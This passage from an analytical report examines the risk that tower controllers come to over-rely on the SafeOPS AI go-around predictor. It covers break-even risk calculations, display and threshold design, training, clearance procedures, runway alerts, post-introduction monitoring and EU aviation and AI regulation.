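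That agreement is plausible, because controllers already work in a way that lets them be surprised by the timing of a go-around and still have a plan for it. But it assumes they would keep preparing as well as they do today, and the risk analysis was meant to examine whether they would.

The case for the tool depends on controllers acting differently when they see a warning, for example by holding back a departure or preparing more carefully. Abate and Humm assume that controllers would behave as they do now on all other approaches. That may be true, but the remark about a "loose plan B" suggests that preparation varies in quality. A controller who planned carefully only for approaches with a warning could still truthfully say that they always had a plan for the others.

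The same controller wrote that when spacing a heavy departure and a lighter arrival, "we do not consider the MAP" (missed approach procedure), and that they rely on an immediate turn instead. That immediate turn is part of what makes the close spacing acceptable, so a tool that delayed the turn would add risk.

The self-reports still deserve some weight, because controllers were describing a habit that they learn in training and use every day, and nobody in any of the groups predicted that they would stop preparing. The answers are good evidence that controllers do not intend to treat a missing warning as a guarantee of a landing, but poor evidence of what they would do after thousands of landings without a warning. Over-reliance would probably develop gradually and be hard for them to notice.

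Abate and Humm also argue that an unsafe clearance would require the controller to make two fundamental errors, treating a forecast as a certainty and using it to give a clearance when a more cautious option was available. They call this "proactive misuse". The term fits the runway crossing, where the controller must do something forbidden, but not the missing plan B, where the controller gives a clearance that is normal today and omits the preparation behind it.

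### How much lost preparation would cancel the benefit

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much over-confidence the tool could tolerate. Suppose every go-around carries the same average risk today, and call that risk 1. Now suppose, very generously, that a go-around with a warning carries no risk at all. The remaining risk comes from the share of go-arounds that the predictor misses, which is 1 minus the recall r. If controllers are less prepared for these, the risk of each one is multiplied by a factor k. The total risk is the same as today when

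(1 − r) × k = 1, so k = 1 / (1 − r)

At Munich (Airport 2), the first version had a recall of 0.2135 at 4 nautical miles. The break-even factor is 1 / 0.7865, or 1.27, so the whole benefit would be gone if missed go-arounds became 27% riskier because controllers were less prepared. At Frankfurt (Airport 1), the recall was 0.4281 and the factor is 1 / 0.5719, or 1.75, so the risk of missed go-arounds could rise by 75% before the benefit was gone.

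The table also includes the later Munich version at 6 nautical miles and a less optimistic case in which a warning removes only half the risk of a go-around.

| Predictor and distance | Recall | Break-even rise if warnings remove all risk | Break-even rise if warnings remove half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, first version, 4 NM | 43% | 75% | 37% |
| Munich, first version, 4 NM | 21% | 27% | 14% |
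| Munich, later version, 6 NM | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Suppose that controllers now have a plan for every arrival and that a missed go-around is three times as risky without one, though the factor of three is a guess. With warnings that removed all risk, the benefit at Munich would disappear if controllers had no plan for about one in seven of the arrivals that received no warning. At Frankfurt the figure would be about three in eight. A controller who skipped the plan once in a hundred arrivals would raise the risk of missed go-arounds by only 2%. The tool would make operations less safe only if controllers prepared much less, or if its warnings were much less useful than assumed here.

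These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what would happen in a tower. The calculation leaves out false warnings and the extra instructions that warnings might prompt. It also treats all go-arounds alike, although most involve no conflicting traffic and carry little risk that the controller could reduce. If late go-arounds are both the hardest to handle and the most likely to be missed, the tolerable rise is smaller than the one in the table. Go-arounds that the controller orders have the opposite effect, because they do not surprise the controller.

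A warning also can't remove every danger of a go-around. In their 2021 review, Humm and Abate cite a finding that one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially unsafe outcome, such as low fuel or an aircraft exceeding its performance limits. Clearing all other traffic out of the way would not prevent such problems.

### The project's reply

Abate and Humm recognised that the absence of a warning could make a controller over-confident, but argued that it would not. Controllers already learn to keep several plans in mind, and they would learn what the tool's predictions mean before using it. The project also intended to write guidelines forbidding the tool's use to predict landings. In the workshops, controllers said they wanted to know when a go-around was almost certain and would otherwise carry on as they do now, ready for one at any time.

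On this view, the tool's low recall offers some protection, because a controller who knows that it misses about four in five go-arounds has little reason to be reassured when it gives no warning. Abate and Humm expected controllers to be more tempted to take a missing warning as confirmation of a landing if a future version caught more go-arounds.

They are probably right about the temptation, but a better predictor could also offset more of the resulting risk. With a recall of 90%, the break-even factor would be 10. Even if controllers dropped the plan B altogether and missed go-arounds became three times as risky, the total risk would be 30% of today's, provided that warnings removed all risk from the others. With Munich's recall, the same behaviour would make the total about 2.4 times today's. The danger is greatest when a tool misses most go-arounds and controllers trust it as if it caught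 nearly all of them.

The project's other results mostly concern warnings that appear. SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool*, a poster about the simulation with controllers, reports a safety benefit when a correct warning comes before the preceding departure is cleared for take-off. False warnings reduced capacity and increased workload. CORDIS describes this loss of capacity as negligible compared with the expected overall gain. These findings don't address whether controllers would prepare less when they saw no warning.

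Abate and Humm propose that an airport's safety managers put numbers in the fault trees using a method based on HEART, an established technique for estimating human error. The managers would start with a standard error rate for the type of task and raise it for conditions such as time pressure, fatigue or high workload. The tool would generally lower the estimate by making those conditions less severe. Over-confidence would need a separate entry, because the method would otherwise count the tool's help but not any preparation the tool might lead controllers to skip.

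They also call for real-time simulations with and without the tool, to see whether controllers change their actions in response to a prediction "or absence of it". Such tests are hard to arrange. In *Subset simulation based operational risk assessment of procedures*, Holzapfel and colleagues (2024) note that they could run only a very limited number of simulations because few controllers were available, and they use computer simulation to assess how often aircraft would come too close. A computer can run rare encounters far more often than people can, but someone still has to specify how quickly the simulated controller responds to a go-around without a warning.

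## How the prediction is shown

The display's designer decides how much of the model's go-around probability the controller sees. The controller's confidence depends partly on how likely a go-around must be before a warning appears, whether the warning is a colour or a number, whether the display gives a reason, whether it ever forecasts a landing, and what happens when the estimate changes.

### The trial display

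For their nine interviews, Humm and Abate used a program that imitated the tower's radar screen. An aircraft on final approach appeared as a yellow diamond with its call sign, altitude and speed beside it. If the tool predicted a go-around, the diamond and call sign changed colour. The program could also vary the colour with the model's confidence, show the probability as a percentage and list factors behind the warning.

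The interviewers had 23 questions, most based on general rules of good interface design, such as letting users see what state a system is in. They kept the conversation open and didn't ask every controller the same questions, so the answers to a question don't always add up to nine.

### A percentage or a plain sign

Six of the nine controllers concluded that a percentage would distract them and preferred to see only a warning when it exceeded a threshold, typically 90% or higher. Two found the percentage hard to understand and said that working out what it meant would take a lot of their attention. Four said they might mistake a number next to the call sign for part of the call sign.

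Two controllers said they understood the probability. One liked being able to watch it change, because a rising or falling value would give a better picture than a fixed one.

These preferences are tentative. Some controllers changed their views during the discussion, and even in a random sample, six out of nine would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 30% to 93% of all controllers. A controller may also prefer a plain sign but plan better with a number, or the reverse, and the interviews could not test that.

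Humm and Abate drew four main recommendations from the interviews and from general design guidance:

- Show only go-arounds that are highly likely, even if the tool then misses many others.
- Give the warning as early as possible.
- Show as little information as possible.
- Use the colours and markings that controllers already know.

They prefer a later warning to a less accurate one. They would keep medium and low probabilities off the screen, partly because a less likely go-around would not be a "true and certain reflection" of what the aircraft is doing. The same is true of a 90% forecast, because at 4 nautical miles the aircraft is still descending towards the runway, and one in ten aircraft with that forecast will land.

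Abate and Humm say that controllers should be able to read a warning as "almost certain". This is a reasonable simplification for warnings, which are usually right. However, it gets controllers used to treating the tool's output as fact, and that output is far more often an unchanged symbol than a warning.

Showing controllers a percentage would not necessarily make them more cautious. People misread probabilities as both higher and lower than they are, and a controller looks at each arrival for only a few seconds. At Munich, an arrival without a warning has on average a 0.28% chance of going around. A display in whole percentages would round this to "0%", which a controller might find more reassuring than no number at all.

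### Moving the threshold

The controllers wanted each warning to have at least a 90% chance of being right. SafeOPS reported 90% precision, which is an average over all warnings, so some of them may have had a much lower chance of being right.

*Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard curves that the project considered when choosing the threshold. One plots recall against the share of landings that receive a false warning, and the other plots precision against recall. Each point on a curve corresponds to a possible threshold.

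The table gives an invented example. It assumes that 350 of 100,000 arrivals go around and that the model's probabilities are accurate. Munich handles 100,000 arrivals in about eleven months.

| Lowest probability that triggers a warning | Correct warnings | False warnings | Missed go-arounds | Go-arounds per 10,000 arrivals without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 5 | 275 | 28 |
| 50% | 110 | 20 | 240 | 24 |
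| 10% | 170 | 260 | 180 | 18 |
| 1% | 230 | 2,200 | 120 | 12 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% adds 35 correct warnings and 15 false ones. Lowering it further to 10% adds 60 correct warnings but 240 false ones, and most warnings are then false.

A plain colour change also gives the controller the same warning for arrivals with different chances of going around. With the threshold at 50%, the 80 arrivals with a predicted go-around probability above 90% go around 94% of the time, and the 50 with a probability between 50% and 90% go around 70% of the time.

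Controllers still need a plan B at all of these thresholds. Even at 1%, which produces about seven warnings a day, the tool misses a third of all go-arounds.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of warning is worth. Let G be the benefit of a correct warning and F the cost of a false one. For an arrival with probability p of going around, a warning is worth giving if

pG > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + G)

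A threshold of 90% is right if a false warning does nine times as much harm as a correct warning does good. The interviews don't suggest that much harm. The controllers thought a false warning might reduce capacity but would not be a safety problem. In the SafeOPS simulation, false warnings also added to their workload.

The better argument for a high threshold is that controllers would stop using a tool that was often wrong. Seven of the nine controllers interviewed said their use would depend on the tool's reliability, and that they would want to be able to turn it off if it was inaccurate. But the interviews did not establish how many false warnings they would tolerate. Controllers in American en route centres kept responding to conflict alerts although almost half were false, so a 90% threshold may be stricter than necessary.

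As a compromise, the display could use a second, fainter colour for arrivals whose predicted chance of landing is between 10% and 90%. In the example, that would mark 350 extra arrivals, about one a day, and 95 of them would go around. This would hardly clutter the screen, but controllers would have to remember what a rarely seen colour meant. They might also feel even safer about an arrival with neither colour.

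Zuazo Angulo's LandIA web page colours arrivals by estimated risk, and Rodrigues and Creen's calibrated forecasts would also suit a graded display. No known trial has tested either one with controllers, or compared a graded display with a single threshold.

### Whether the display ever predicts a landing

Beller and colleagues write in their guidelines that the absence of a go-around prediction does not imply a landing prediction. The trial display was more consistent with this than some of the project's wording. An arrival without a warning stayed yellow, the colour it already had because it was on final approach.

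Green would have been a poor choice of symbol color for these arrivals. Humm and Abate's design requirements reserve red for danger, yellow for caution and green for a normal or ready state, so a green symbol would in effect be a landing forecast, even if the manual never called it one.

Training material and menus can use the wording "no go-around warning" instead of "predicted landing". This wording is more accurate and takes almost no effort to adopt, but the argument for it is based only on reasoning, because no known study has compared the two wordings with controllers. The effect may be small, since the radar screen shows controllers a yellow diamond and no words.

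Another option is to express the remaining risk as a natural frequency, a count of cases instead of a percentage. "Of 10,000 arrivals without a warning, 28 go around" describes the same result as "99.72% of landing predictions are correct", but it draws attention to the exceptions. The count would be useless next to each aircraft, because it is an average for all arrivals without a warning. It would fit better in the reference document that seven of the nine controllers wanted, which would define each colour and list what the tool cannot do.

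There is also no known test of this wording with controllers. People can still make mistakes with counts. Humm and Abate calculated their results per 10,000 approaches and still seem to have confused false warnings with missed go-arounds.

### What an unchanged symbol can hide

A controller who sees a yellow diamond cannot tell which of these is true:

- The model has estimated the probability, and it is below the threshold.
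- The aircraft has not reached the first point at which the model makes an estimate, which was 6 nautical miles out in the later Munich version.
- The predictor has stopped working or has no data for this aircraft.
- There is a warning, but other information on the screen covers it.

Humm and Abate consider a go-around warning advisory, so the project's requirements include a way to hide it when more important information needs the same space. They also advise against moving it to the centre of the controller's view, and accept that a controller may notice it only when looking directly at the aircraft, which could take a while in busy traffic. They cite research in which controllers with a high workload overlooked even the small blinking red tag of a conflict alert.

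An older tool, Area Proximity Warning, had a similar fault. It alerts controllers when an aircraft enters restricted airspace or is about to. In a version documented in 2009, a map of the area could cover the tool's boundary marking, leaving controllers no visual cue when the alert area became active or inactive. Humm and Abate don't know whether newer versions still have this problem.

A sign such as "go-around predictor unavailable" would at least reveal a breakdown. Guidance for a tool that warns of aircraft flying too low calls for a test function, so that staff can always make sure it is working. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a related aim for AI in aviation, which Beller and colleagues summarise as checking that operating conditions stay within acceptable limits and that performance is as expected.

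The first of SafeOPS's 16 design requirements is to keep users informed about what is going on. Humm and Abate discuss informing users about the aircraft, but not about whether the predictor is running. This omission matters more because the tool can be turned off, and a controller taking over from a colleague might not know that it was off.

A permanent "predictor working" sign would need only one place on the screen, and it would reveal a complete failure that controllers might otherwise not suspect for nearly two weeks. It would not reveal that a model still running had become worse at detecting go-arounds. The sign might even do harm if controllers took it to mean that the tool had checked every yellow diamond and found it safe.

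### When the estimate changes

The controllers wanted a warning to stay steady rather than come and go as the probability crossed the threshold, but they also wanted the display to update instantly when the system detected that something had changed.

Humm and Abate recommend that a warning not disappear without some notice to the controller. In Abate and Humm's version, the "GA" label stays until the aircraft has landed or completed the go-around.

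Suppose the model gives an arrival a 92% chance of going around when it is 6 nautical miles out and a 40% chance when it is 4 miles out. If the warning disappears, the controller may conclude that the aircraft will land, although its chance of a go-around is still more than 100 times the base rate. If the warning stays, a symbol meant for almost certain go-arounds now marks an aircraft that will probably land. Keeping the warning is usually less harmful because it delays a departure, while removing it could lead the controller to release a departure just ahead of a go-around.

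If a warning stays on once it appears, one estimate that crosses the threshold is enough to flag an arrival. The tool then catches more go-arounds, but it may also give more false warnings than the figures for a single distance suggest.

The trial display did not distinguish a predicted go-around from one that had begun. Controllers suggested orange for a predicted go-around and red for one that had begun. This would match the colours of conflict alerts and the red frame that already marks a go-around on the electronic flight strips. Two controllers thought red might work for the prediction, but others objected that red usually means an emergency. Two controllers thought magenta might be too distracting, and two who were interviewed together pointed out that it already marks first contact on the flight strips.

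Humm and Abate recommend adding the letters "GA" so that the meaning does not depend on colour alone. The letters would also be a useful reminder, because at Munich's rate a controller might go weeks without seeing a warning. Only two of the nine said they would recognise the design after a long gap, though some may not have been asked.

Showing forecasts and facts in separate colours would help with over-confidence because controllers could tell them apart. According to Beller and colleagues, some of the users SafeOPS consulted early in the project would have been happy with just a fast, reliable sign that a go-around had begun, without any forecast.

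A detector of this kind would remove some or all of the delay between the start of a go-around and the crew's call. Its alert would usually come too late for the controller to hold back a departure, but it could in principle show every go-around, including those the predictor misses. Controllers could also interpret the absence of an alert more easily, since it would mean only that the detector had not found a go-around under way.

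Beller and colleagues say a detector would be easier to introduce than a predictor, for economic and regulatory reasons. Their workshops suggested that forecasts could bring further benefits, and prediction was the project's research topic. A display could combine both, with the detector covering the go-arounds that the predictor misses. Controllers might then feel less need to prepare on their own, so the combined display would need the same tests of over-confidence as the predictor.

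### Whether to give a reason

Two of the nine controllers said the cause of the predicted go-around was the only important information missing from the display. Four said that reading the cause would take too long when time was short. When asked about details such as weather, fuel and the stability of the approach, all nine thought these could be useful, but seven wanted them only on request, and the other two wanted no extra text or numbers.

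All nine agreed that how useful information on request is would depend on traffic and weather. A controller would have time to read it when an arrival is 8 to 10 nautical miles out and there is little other traffic. However, the predictor gives few warnings that early, and once the arrival is 4 nautical miles out, the next take-off clearance may be due in only about half a minute.

This fits EASA's guidance that developers should match the timing and detail of an explanation to the user's needs and the urgency of the situation. An engineer or accident investigator needs a detailed account of how the model works, but a controller needs a short, unambiguous one.

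SafeOPS produced its explanations with SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features that contributed to it:

model output = average output + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

A feature with a positive contribution, such as a high ground speed, raised this estimate relative to the average, and one with a negative contribution lowered it. Averaging the size of each feature's contributions over many flights shows which features matter most overall.

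The contributions explain the model's estimate but may not explain the go-around itself. With the first Munich model, for example, a controller might see "go-around likely because of the week of the year", which would not help them choose a heading and might make them doubt a correct warning.

In an example from Abate and Humm, several crews report strong crosswinds and the display then gives wind as the cause of a predicted go-around, which makes controllers more inclined to trust the tool. The controllers already knew about the wind, however, and the model's estimate used a weather report of the same wind. The explanation shows that the model is using a sensible factor, but it is not independent evidence that this aircraft will go around.

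Humm and Abate cite research suggesting that people come to trust a model when its reasoning matches how they think it should reason. A plausible explanation could therefore raise trust without making the forecast more accurate.

Two other European projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, set out to test explanations with controllers. MAHALO compared an AI trained to find efficient solutions to conflicts between aircraft with one trained to imitate controllers, and varied how much each explained. ARTIMATION planned to compare unexplained advice with explanations given in air traffic control terms, and ordinary screens with a 3D visor. Humm and Abate made their recommendations while both projects were still under way, without the final results.

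Both projects also had a different task from SafeOPS. A controller can examine a proposed solution to a conflict and accept or reject it. With a go-around predictor, over-confidence mostly concerns arrivals for which the display shows no warning, so there is nothing to examine or explain.

SHAP could also explain those estimates, for instance by showing that normal speed and light wind kept the probability low. A controller might find such reasons convincing, but they would come from the same estimate that misses most go-arounds. If controllers can request explanations, it would be safer to offer them only for warnings. Controllers could review other cases after their shift, including go-arounds the tool missed. The HARVIS project similarly recommended that pilots review the AI's data and reasons after the flight.

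## Training, procedures and independent checks

Even with a better display, most go-arounds at Frankfurt and Munich would begin with no warning on the screen. An over-confident controller would already have given a clearance too early or without a backup plan, and would have to improvise. Training can correct how controllers interpret a missing warning. Procedures can limit which clearances they base on it, and alerting systems can detect some of the resulting conflicts. Monitoring can show whether controllers prepare less once they have the tool.

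### Teaching what a missing warning means

SafeOPS expected that every controller would need training before using the tool. Beller and colleagues list four topics for this training: what users should expect of the model's decision process, what counts as appropriate advice, how a trustworthy tool behaves, and, to prevent over-reliance, what can happen when someone acts on the tool's output.

A course would need only a few numbers to teach what the absence of a warning means. At Munich, the predictor missed about four in five go-arounds, so the absence of a warning lowered the chance of one only from 35 to 28 in 10,000. A controller who can explain why those two figures are so close has understood most of what the course needs to teach about missing warnings.

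Most of the controllers interviewed by Humm and Abate asked for a reference document, and two also wanted general guidelines for forecasts below 100%. Another warned that a document covering every option would soon be too long to be practical. Humm and Abate recommend limiting the document to instructions on the new symbols. These would explain what an orange diamond means, but not how often an aircraft with a yellow diamond goes around.

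Abate and Humm report a similar request for guidance on go-around probabilities below 50% and between 50% and 80%. With a warning threshold of 90%, all these arrivals would keep the ordinary yellow symbol, so neither range would appear on the screen. The guidance could then be one sentence telling controllers that, if there is no warning, they should prepare for a go-around exactly as they would without the tool. That would also answer the objection about length.

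Explanation alone may not be enough. Beller and colleagues ask developers to identify human limitations that training can't remove, such as difficulty grasping a displayed probability. Controllers also already know that any arrival may go around, so a lecture would tell them little new. If they stop preparing for go-arounds, the likely cause is habit.

Training could make the problem worse. In their final report, Beller and colleagues recommend using training and debriefing to build trust in the tool. If the examples are mostly correct warnings, controllers may learn to trust the tool in general, including when it shows no warning.

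### Practising missed go-arounds

People seem to learn more from seeing automation fail than from being told that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants supervise a simulated process while doing other tasks, with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

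Participants who had experienced misses in training were less complacent about the alarms afterwards. They also overlooked fewer faults that the aid had failed to report (omission errors). The training had no measurable effect on how carefully they checked the aid's diagnoses or on how often they acted on a wrong one (commission errors).

A go-around without a warning resembles a missed alarm, so the result supports practising such go-arounds as a remedy for controllers' lack of a plan B. It gives no reason to expect that the same practice would make controllers more sceptical of false warnings. However, an experiment with two groups of 12 can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate effect on commission errors.

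Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about training in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

The two publications conflict less than they seem to. In simple practice, the aid usually works, so people have little reason to check it. Bahner and colleagues changed what people experienced during practice, and their comparison group received only the kind of instruction that is inadequate according to the review. Their training also reduced omission errors without eliminating them.

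It is unclear how long the benefit would last in a tower. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that an aid's failures affected how people used it more than its reliable operation did. One rehearsed miss might therefore outweigh several uneventful approaches, but perhaps not the thousands that a controller handles between refresher courses.

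Ordinary work would provide some reminders. A Munich controller with 60 arrivals a shift would see a missed go-around about every six shifts, but hardly any would be difficult to handle. A simulator exercise can supply the difficult ones. Several features would make it more useful:

- The predictor is on, and about four go-arounds happen without a warning for every one with a warning, as at Munich. If every go-around in the exercise came with a warning, controllers would learn the wrong lesson.
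- A departure on a conflicting route is ahead of some of the arrivals that go around.
- Some sessions contain no go-around, because controllers who expect one will prepare for it.
- The instructor times the first useful instruction after the arrival starts to climb.

These features are inferences from the experiments and the predictor's error rates, and no known study has tested such an exercise with tower controllers.

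European licensing rules already provide occasions for this training. Under Regulation (EU) 2015/340, controllers receive conversion training when their working environment changes. They also receive refresher training while they hold a unit endorsement, the part of the licence that allows them to work at a particular tower. Each endorsement lasts at most three years. If the effect of the training fades within months, one exercise every three years would do little.

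Debriefings could fill the gap. Three of the five controllers in Abate and Humm's workshops suggested using risk information in training, debriefings or preparatory meetings. At the traffic level in SafeOPS's Munich data, the predictor would miss 20 to 25 go-arounds a month. An instructor could replay one of these, pause just before the aircraft climbs and ask what the controller would do if a departure had just left the runway. The exercise would remind controllers why they need a plan, even if the go-around itself caused no trouble.

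### Delaying a clearance but never justifying one

A simple rule for using the predictor would be that controllers may delay a clearance because of a forecast but never issue one because of it. SafeOPS did not state this rule explicitly, but its reports contain most of it. Beller and colleagues rule out basing a take-off clearance on the absence of a warning. Abate and Humm also planned guidelines stating that a warning does not guarantee a go-around. Extending these statements to every clearance is an inference, and the table shows what that would mean in practice.

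| Decision | If there is a warning | If there is no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Line up a departure | May hold it beside the runway | Decide as if there were no predictor |
| Clear a waiting departure for take-off | May hold it, but it blocks the runway | Decide as if there were no predictor |
| Cancel a take-off already under way | Not because of the warning alone | Decide as if there were no predictor |
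| Let a vehicle cross | Not because of the warning | Decide as if there were no predictor |
| Clear the arrival to land | May do so if the runway will be free | Decide as if there were no predictor |

A delay can have side effects. In the SafeOPS simulation (second row), it left the runway blocked and forced the arrival to go around. The rule is therefore easiest to apply when the warning comes before the departure lines up.

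The rule would reduce capacity very little compared with today's operations. Beller and colleagues estimated from the simulation that it would improve safety in about 10 of every 300,000 approaches and reduce capacity in about 4. The estimate is based on a handful of simulated situations, but even several times as many delays would be hard to notice. When an arrival has no warning, the controller works as before, so the rule doesn't affect capacity.

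The airport could gain capacity by ignoring the rule, which would create pressure to do so. At 140 knots, shortening the gaps between arrivals from 4 nautical miles to 3.5 raises the number of possible landings from 35 to 40 an hour. If managers believed the predictor had made tight gaps safer, they might ask approach controllers for shorter ones or expect tower controllers to fit departures into gaps that tower controllers now refuse.

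Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management aims for both a large improvement in safety and 60% more traffic in 2035 than in 2012. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that these goals may be hard to reconcile. Yet they also write that the tool could indicate, for each approach, whether today's procedures provide sufficient safety margins. Taken literally, this means controllers could treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the margins are sufficient, which contradicts the paper's own advice on take-off clearances.

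Their proposed cost-benefit study has a related weakness. They expect it to produce a minimum acceptable precision for the predictor, but the risk when no warning appears depends on recall, for which they propose no minimum. Raising the warning threshold to meet a precision target would lower recall.

A rule about which reasons controllers may use for a clearance is also hard to enforce, because a supervisor can see when a controller cleared a departure but not whether the absence of a warning influenced the decision. The airport could instead set a minimum distance that the arriving aircraft must be away when a controller clears a take-off, and keep it the same whether the predictor is on or off. Supervisors could then check the logs to see whether controllers complied.

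A minimum distance would limit early clearances but would not ensure that the controller had a plan. The airport could provide one by agreeing on a standard response for each pair of conflicting routes, such as a heading for the arrival and an altitude limit for the departure. A controller who had not prepared fully would then have less to work out. Standard responses can be wrong, as New York's 1,000-foot go-around altitude was in 2008, and they do not cover every mix of traffic.

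### What runway alerts can catch

Many large airports have alerting software that does not depend on any forecast of a go-around. Two types matter most here:

- A runway conflict alert uses measured positions. Surface radar and radio receivers locate aircraft and equipped vehicles. The software gives an alert if one of them is in a protected area around the runway while another is about to land or take off.
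- A conflicting-clearance alert uses the clearances that the controller enters on the electronic flight strips. If the controller clears one aircraft to land and another to cross the same runway, the software can give an alert before either reaches it.

Regulation (EU) 2021/116 gave a group of large airports, including Frankfurt and Munich, until the end of 2025 to introduce alerts for conflicting clearances and for aircraft or vehicles that deviate from their instructions.

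Suppose a false go-around warning leads the controller to let a vehicle cross in front of an arrival. If the arrival already has a landing clearance, the software detects the conflict with the crossing clearance and alerts the controller at once. Otherwise, the controller gets no alert until the arrival is close enough to trigger the position-based one. If that limit were set at 30 seconds from the threshold, for example, an arrival flying at 140 knots would be about 1.2 nautical miles out, and the controller could still order a go-around.

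Both types can fail. Controllers may enter a clearance late, and surveillance may lose track of a vehicle. An airport also has to adjust the software to its own procedures, because a landing clearance given while a departure is still rolling can be legal. If the software gave an alert every time, controllers would soon learn to ignore it.

Neither type can detect a missing plan B, because a departure cleared without one has the same flight strip and position as a departure cleared with one, and leaves the runway just as quickly. The airport could ask controllers to enter a heading for a possible go-around, and the software could check for a blank field. But this would add work on every arrival, and controllers might enter the same heading each time without thinking about the traffic.

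Once the arriving aircraft goes around, the relevant alerts are those for aircraft in flight. Providers often make short-term conflict alerts less sensitive around runways, where aircraft are routinely close together. Below about 1,000 feet, the collision-avoidance system on airliners also gives no instructions to climb or descend.

On a standard 3-degree approach, an aircraft 2 nautical miles from the threshold is about 700 feet above the runway. Nearly all the go-arounds in the SafeOPS data began closer than that, and the one in the project's simulated example began at about 340 feet. Climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, that aircraft would need about 20 seconds to reach 1,000 feet. During that time, separation would depend mainly on the controller and what the crews could see.

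Some converging runways in the United States have a safeguard that doesn't rely on preparation. The controller's radar display shows an area on the approach called an arrival-departure window. The controller does not release a departure from the other runway while an arrival is in the window. This protects against a go-around even if the controller is certain the arrival will land. Using this method for departures and arrivals on the same runway would require much larger gaps.

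Before each take-off clearance, software could also check whether the two routes would conflict if the arrival went around, and suggest a heading. It would need only the routes, speeds and positions of the two aircraft, not a forecast. Beller and colleagues' first guideline is that developers should consider solutions without AI, and this would be one. No known trial has tested it in this form, and controllers might come to depend on the suggested heading as well.

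### Monitoring after introduction

If controllers gradually prepared less, neither they nor their supervisors might notice, so the provider would have to look for signs of it. Beller and colleagues recommend measuring how people and the tool work together, and suggest response times, types of error, workload, trust and users' understanding of the system. Three further measures would bear more directly on over-confidence:

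- The distance of the arrival when the controller clears a departure ahead of it would show whether controllers had begun to accept smaller gaps.
- The time from the start of an unpredicted go-around to the first useful instruction would show whether they were slower to respond.
- Answers to "What would you do if this aircraft went around now?" during simulator exercises would show whether they had a plan.

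The provider would need the same measurements from before it introduced the predictor. It could run the predictor for several months without showing controllers the output, and record which arrivals would have had a warning. For arrivals without a warning, it could then compare how controllers handled them before and after they could see the display. The trial would also measure the predictor's recall on new traffic, which SafeOPS could not do by randomly dividing old flights.

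A change in the gaps controllers accept could be detected quickly. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 nautical miles and the average shrinks by 0.05. Detecting this with 80% probability would take about 1,600 clearances before the introduction and 1,600 after it. At 150 such clearances a day, each period would need less than two weeks of data.

A change in response times would take longer to detect. If response times vary with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, detecting an average delay of 3 seconds would require about 175 go-arounds in each period. At the traffic level in the SafeOPS data, Munich would need seven to nine months after the introduction to collect that many missed go-arounds. Collecting enough of the dangerous cases, which combine bad weather, dense traffic and conflicting routes, would take about 20 years even at SafeOPS's highest estimate of how often they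 occur, so monitoring can't wait for those cases alone.

The standard deviations here are assumptions, and real comparisons would be less clear because weather, traffic and staffing change. The provider could reduce this problem by using the predictor only on randomly chosen days. But if using the predictor made controllers prepare less even on days without it, the comparison would understate the effect.

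Asking controllers questions in a simulator would be the best way to test whether they have a backup plan, because supervisors cannot question them while they are handling live traffic. But controllers in a simulator know they are being tested, so a good answer shows that they can make a backup plan, but it doesn't show that they make one on a quiet day after 200 uneventful landings.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

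Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of any change to its functional system, which consists of people and procedures as well as equipment. It must identify hazards, set safety criteria, evaluate the risks, and specify what it will monitor afterwards to show that the service still meets those criteria. The provider notifies the competent authority of the change, and the authority decides whether to review it.

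This regulation covers the missing plan B better than any AI-specific rule, because the assessment includes how controllers use the tool. But it helps only if the provider recognises the hazard. SafeOPS did not carry out a full safety assessment, and Beller and colleagues say the preliminary one left out detailed data on the model's performance and reliability. The project's fault tree for mid-air collisions also includes no new cause for a missing plan, so a provider that relied on it could miss the hazard.

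Humm and Abate wrote in 2022 that ground-based air traffic systems did not need the formal certification that aircraft electronics do. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 now requires certification of equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions. Whether this requirement covers an advisory go-around predictor would probably depend on the predictor's stated purpose. Certification could confirm that a predictor achieves its specified recall, but the provider would still have to find out how controllers respond to it.

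EASA classifies AI systems by how much of a task they take over. In the 2021 version that SafeOPS used, Level 1A systems help people gather and analyse information, and Level 1B systems support their decisions. Level 2 systems make decisions or carry out actions that a human can override, and Level 3 systems are more autonomous. Beller and colleagues suggest Level 1B for the go-around predictor. A warning that recommends no action could arguably be Level 1A, and the choice affects which of EASA's objectives apply. Even at a low level, a controller can rely too much on a tool that only provides information and stop preparing for a go-around.

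In its second concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA extended the guidance to Level 2 and asked developers to ensure that a system carries no risk of over-reliance. No experiment could show that this risk is zero, so the standard is demanding if taken literally. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory text for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the provisions to particular areas of aviation.

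Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. As adopted, the Act does not apply this article directly to air traffic control. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. However, the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes rules on AI safety components in air traffic management.

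Article 14 could therefore apply in control towers through aviation rules, if regulators considered the predictor a safety component. Whether it is one is debatable, because the predictor is advisory and controllers are supposed to be able to work without it. Knowing that an aid can fail is also a modest safeguard. The comparison group in Bahner and colleagues' experiment knew this, but still overlooked more faults than the people who had seen the aid fail.

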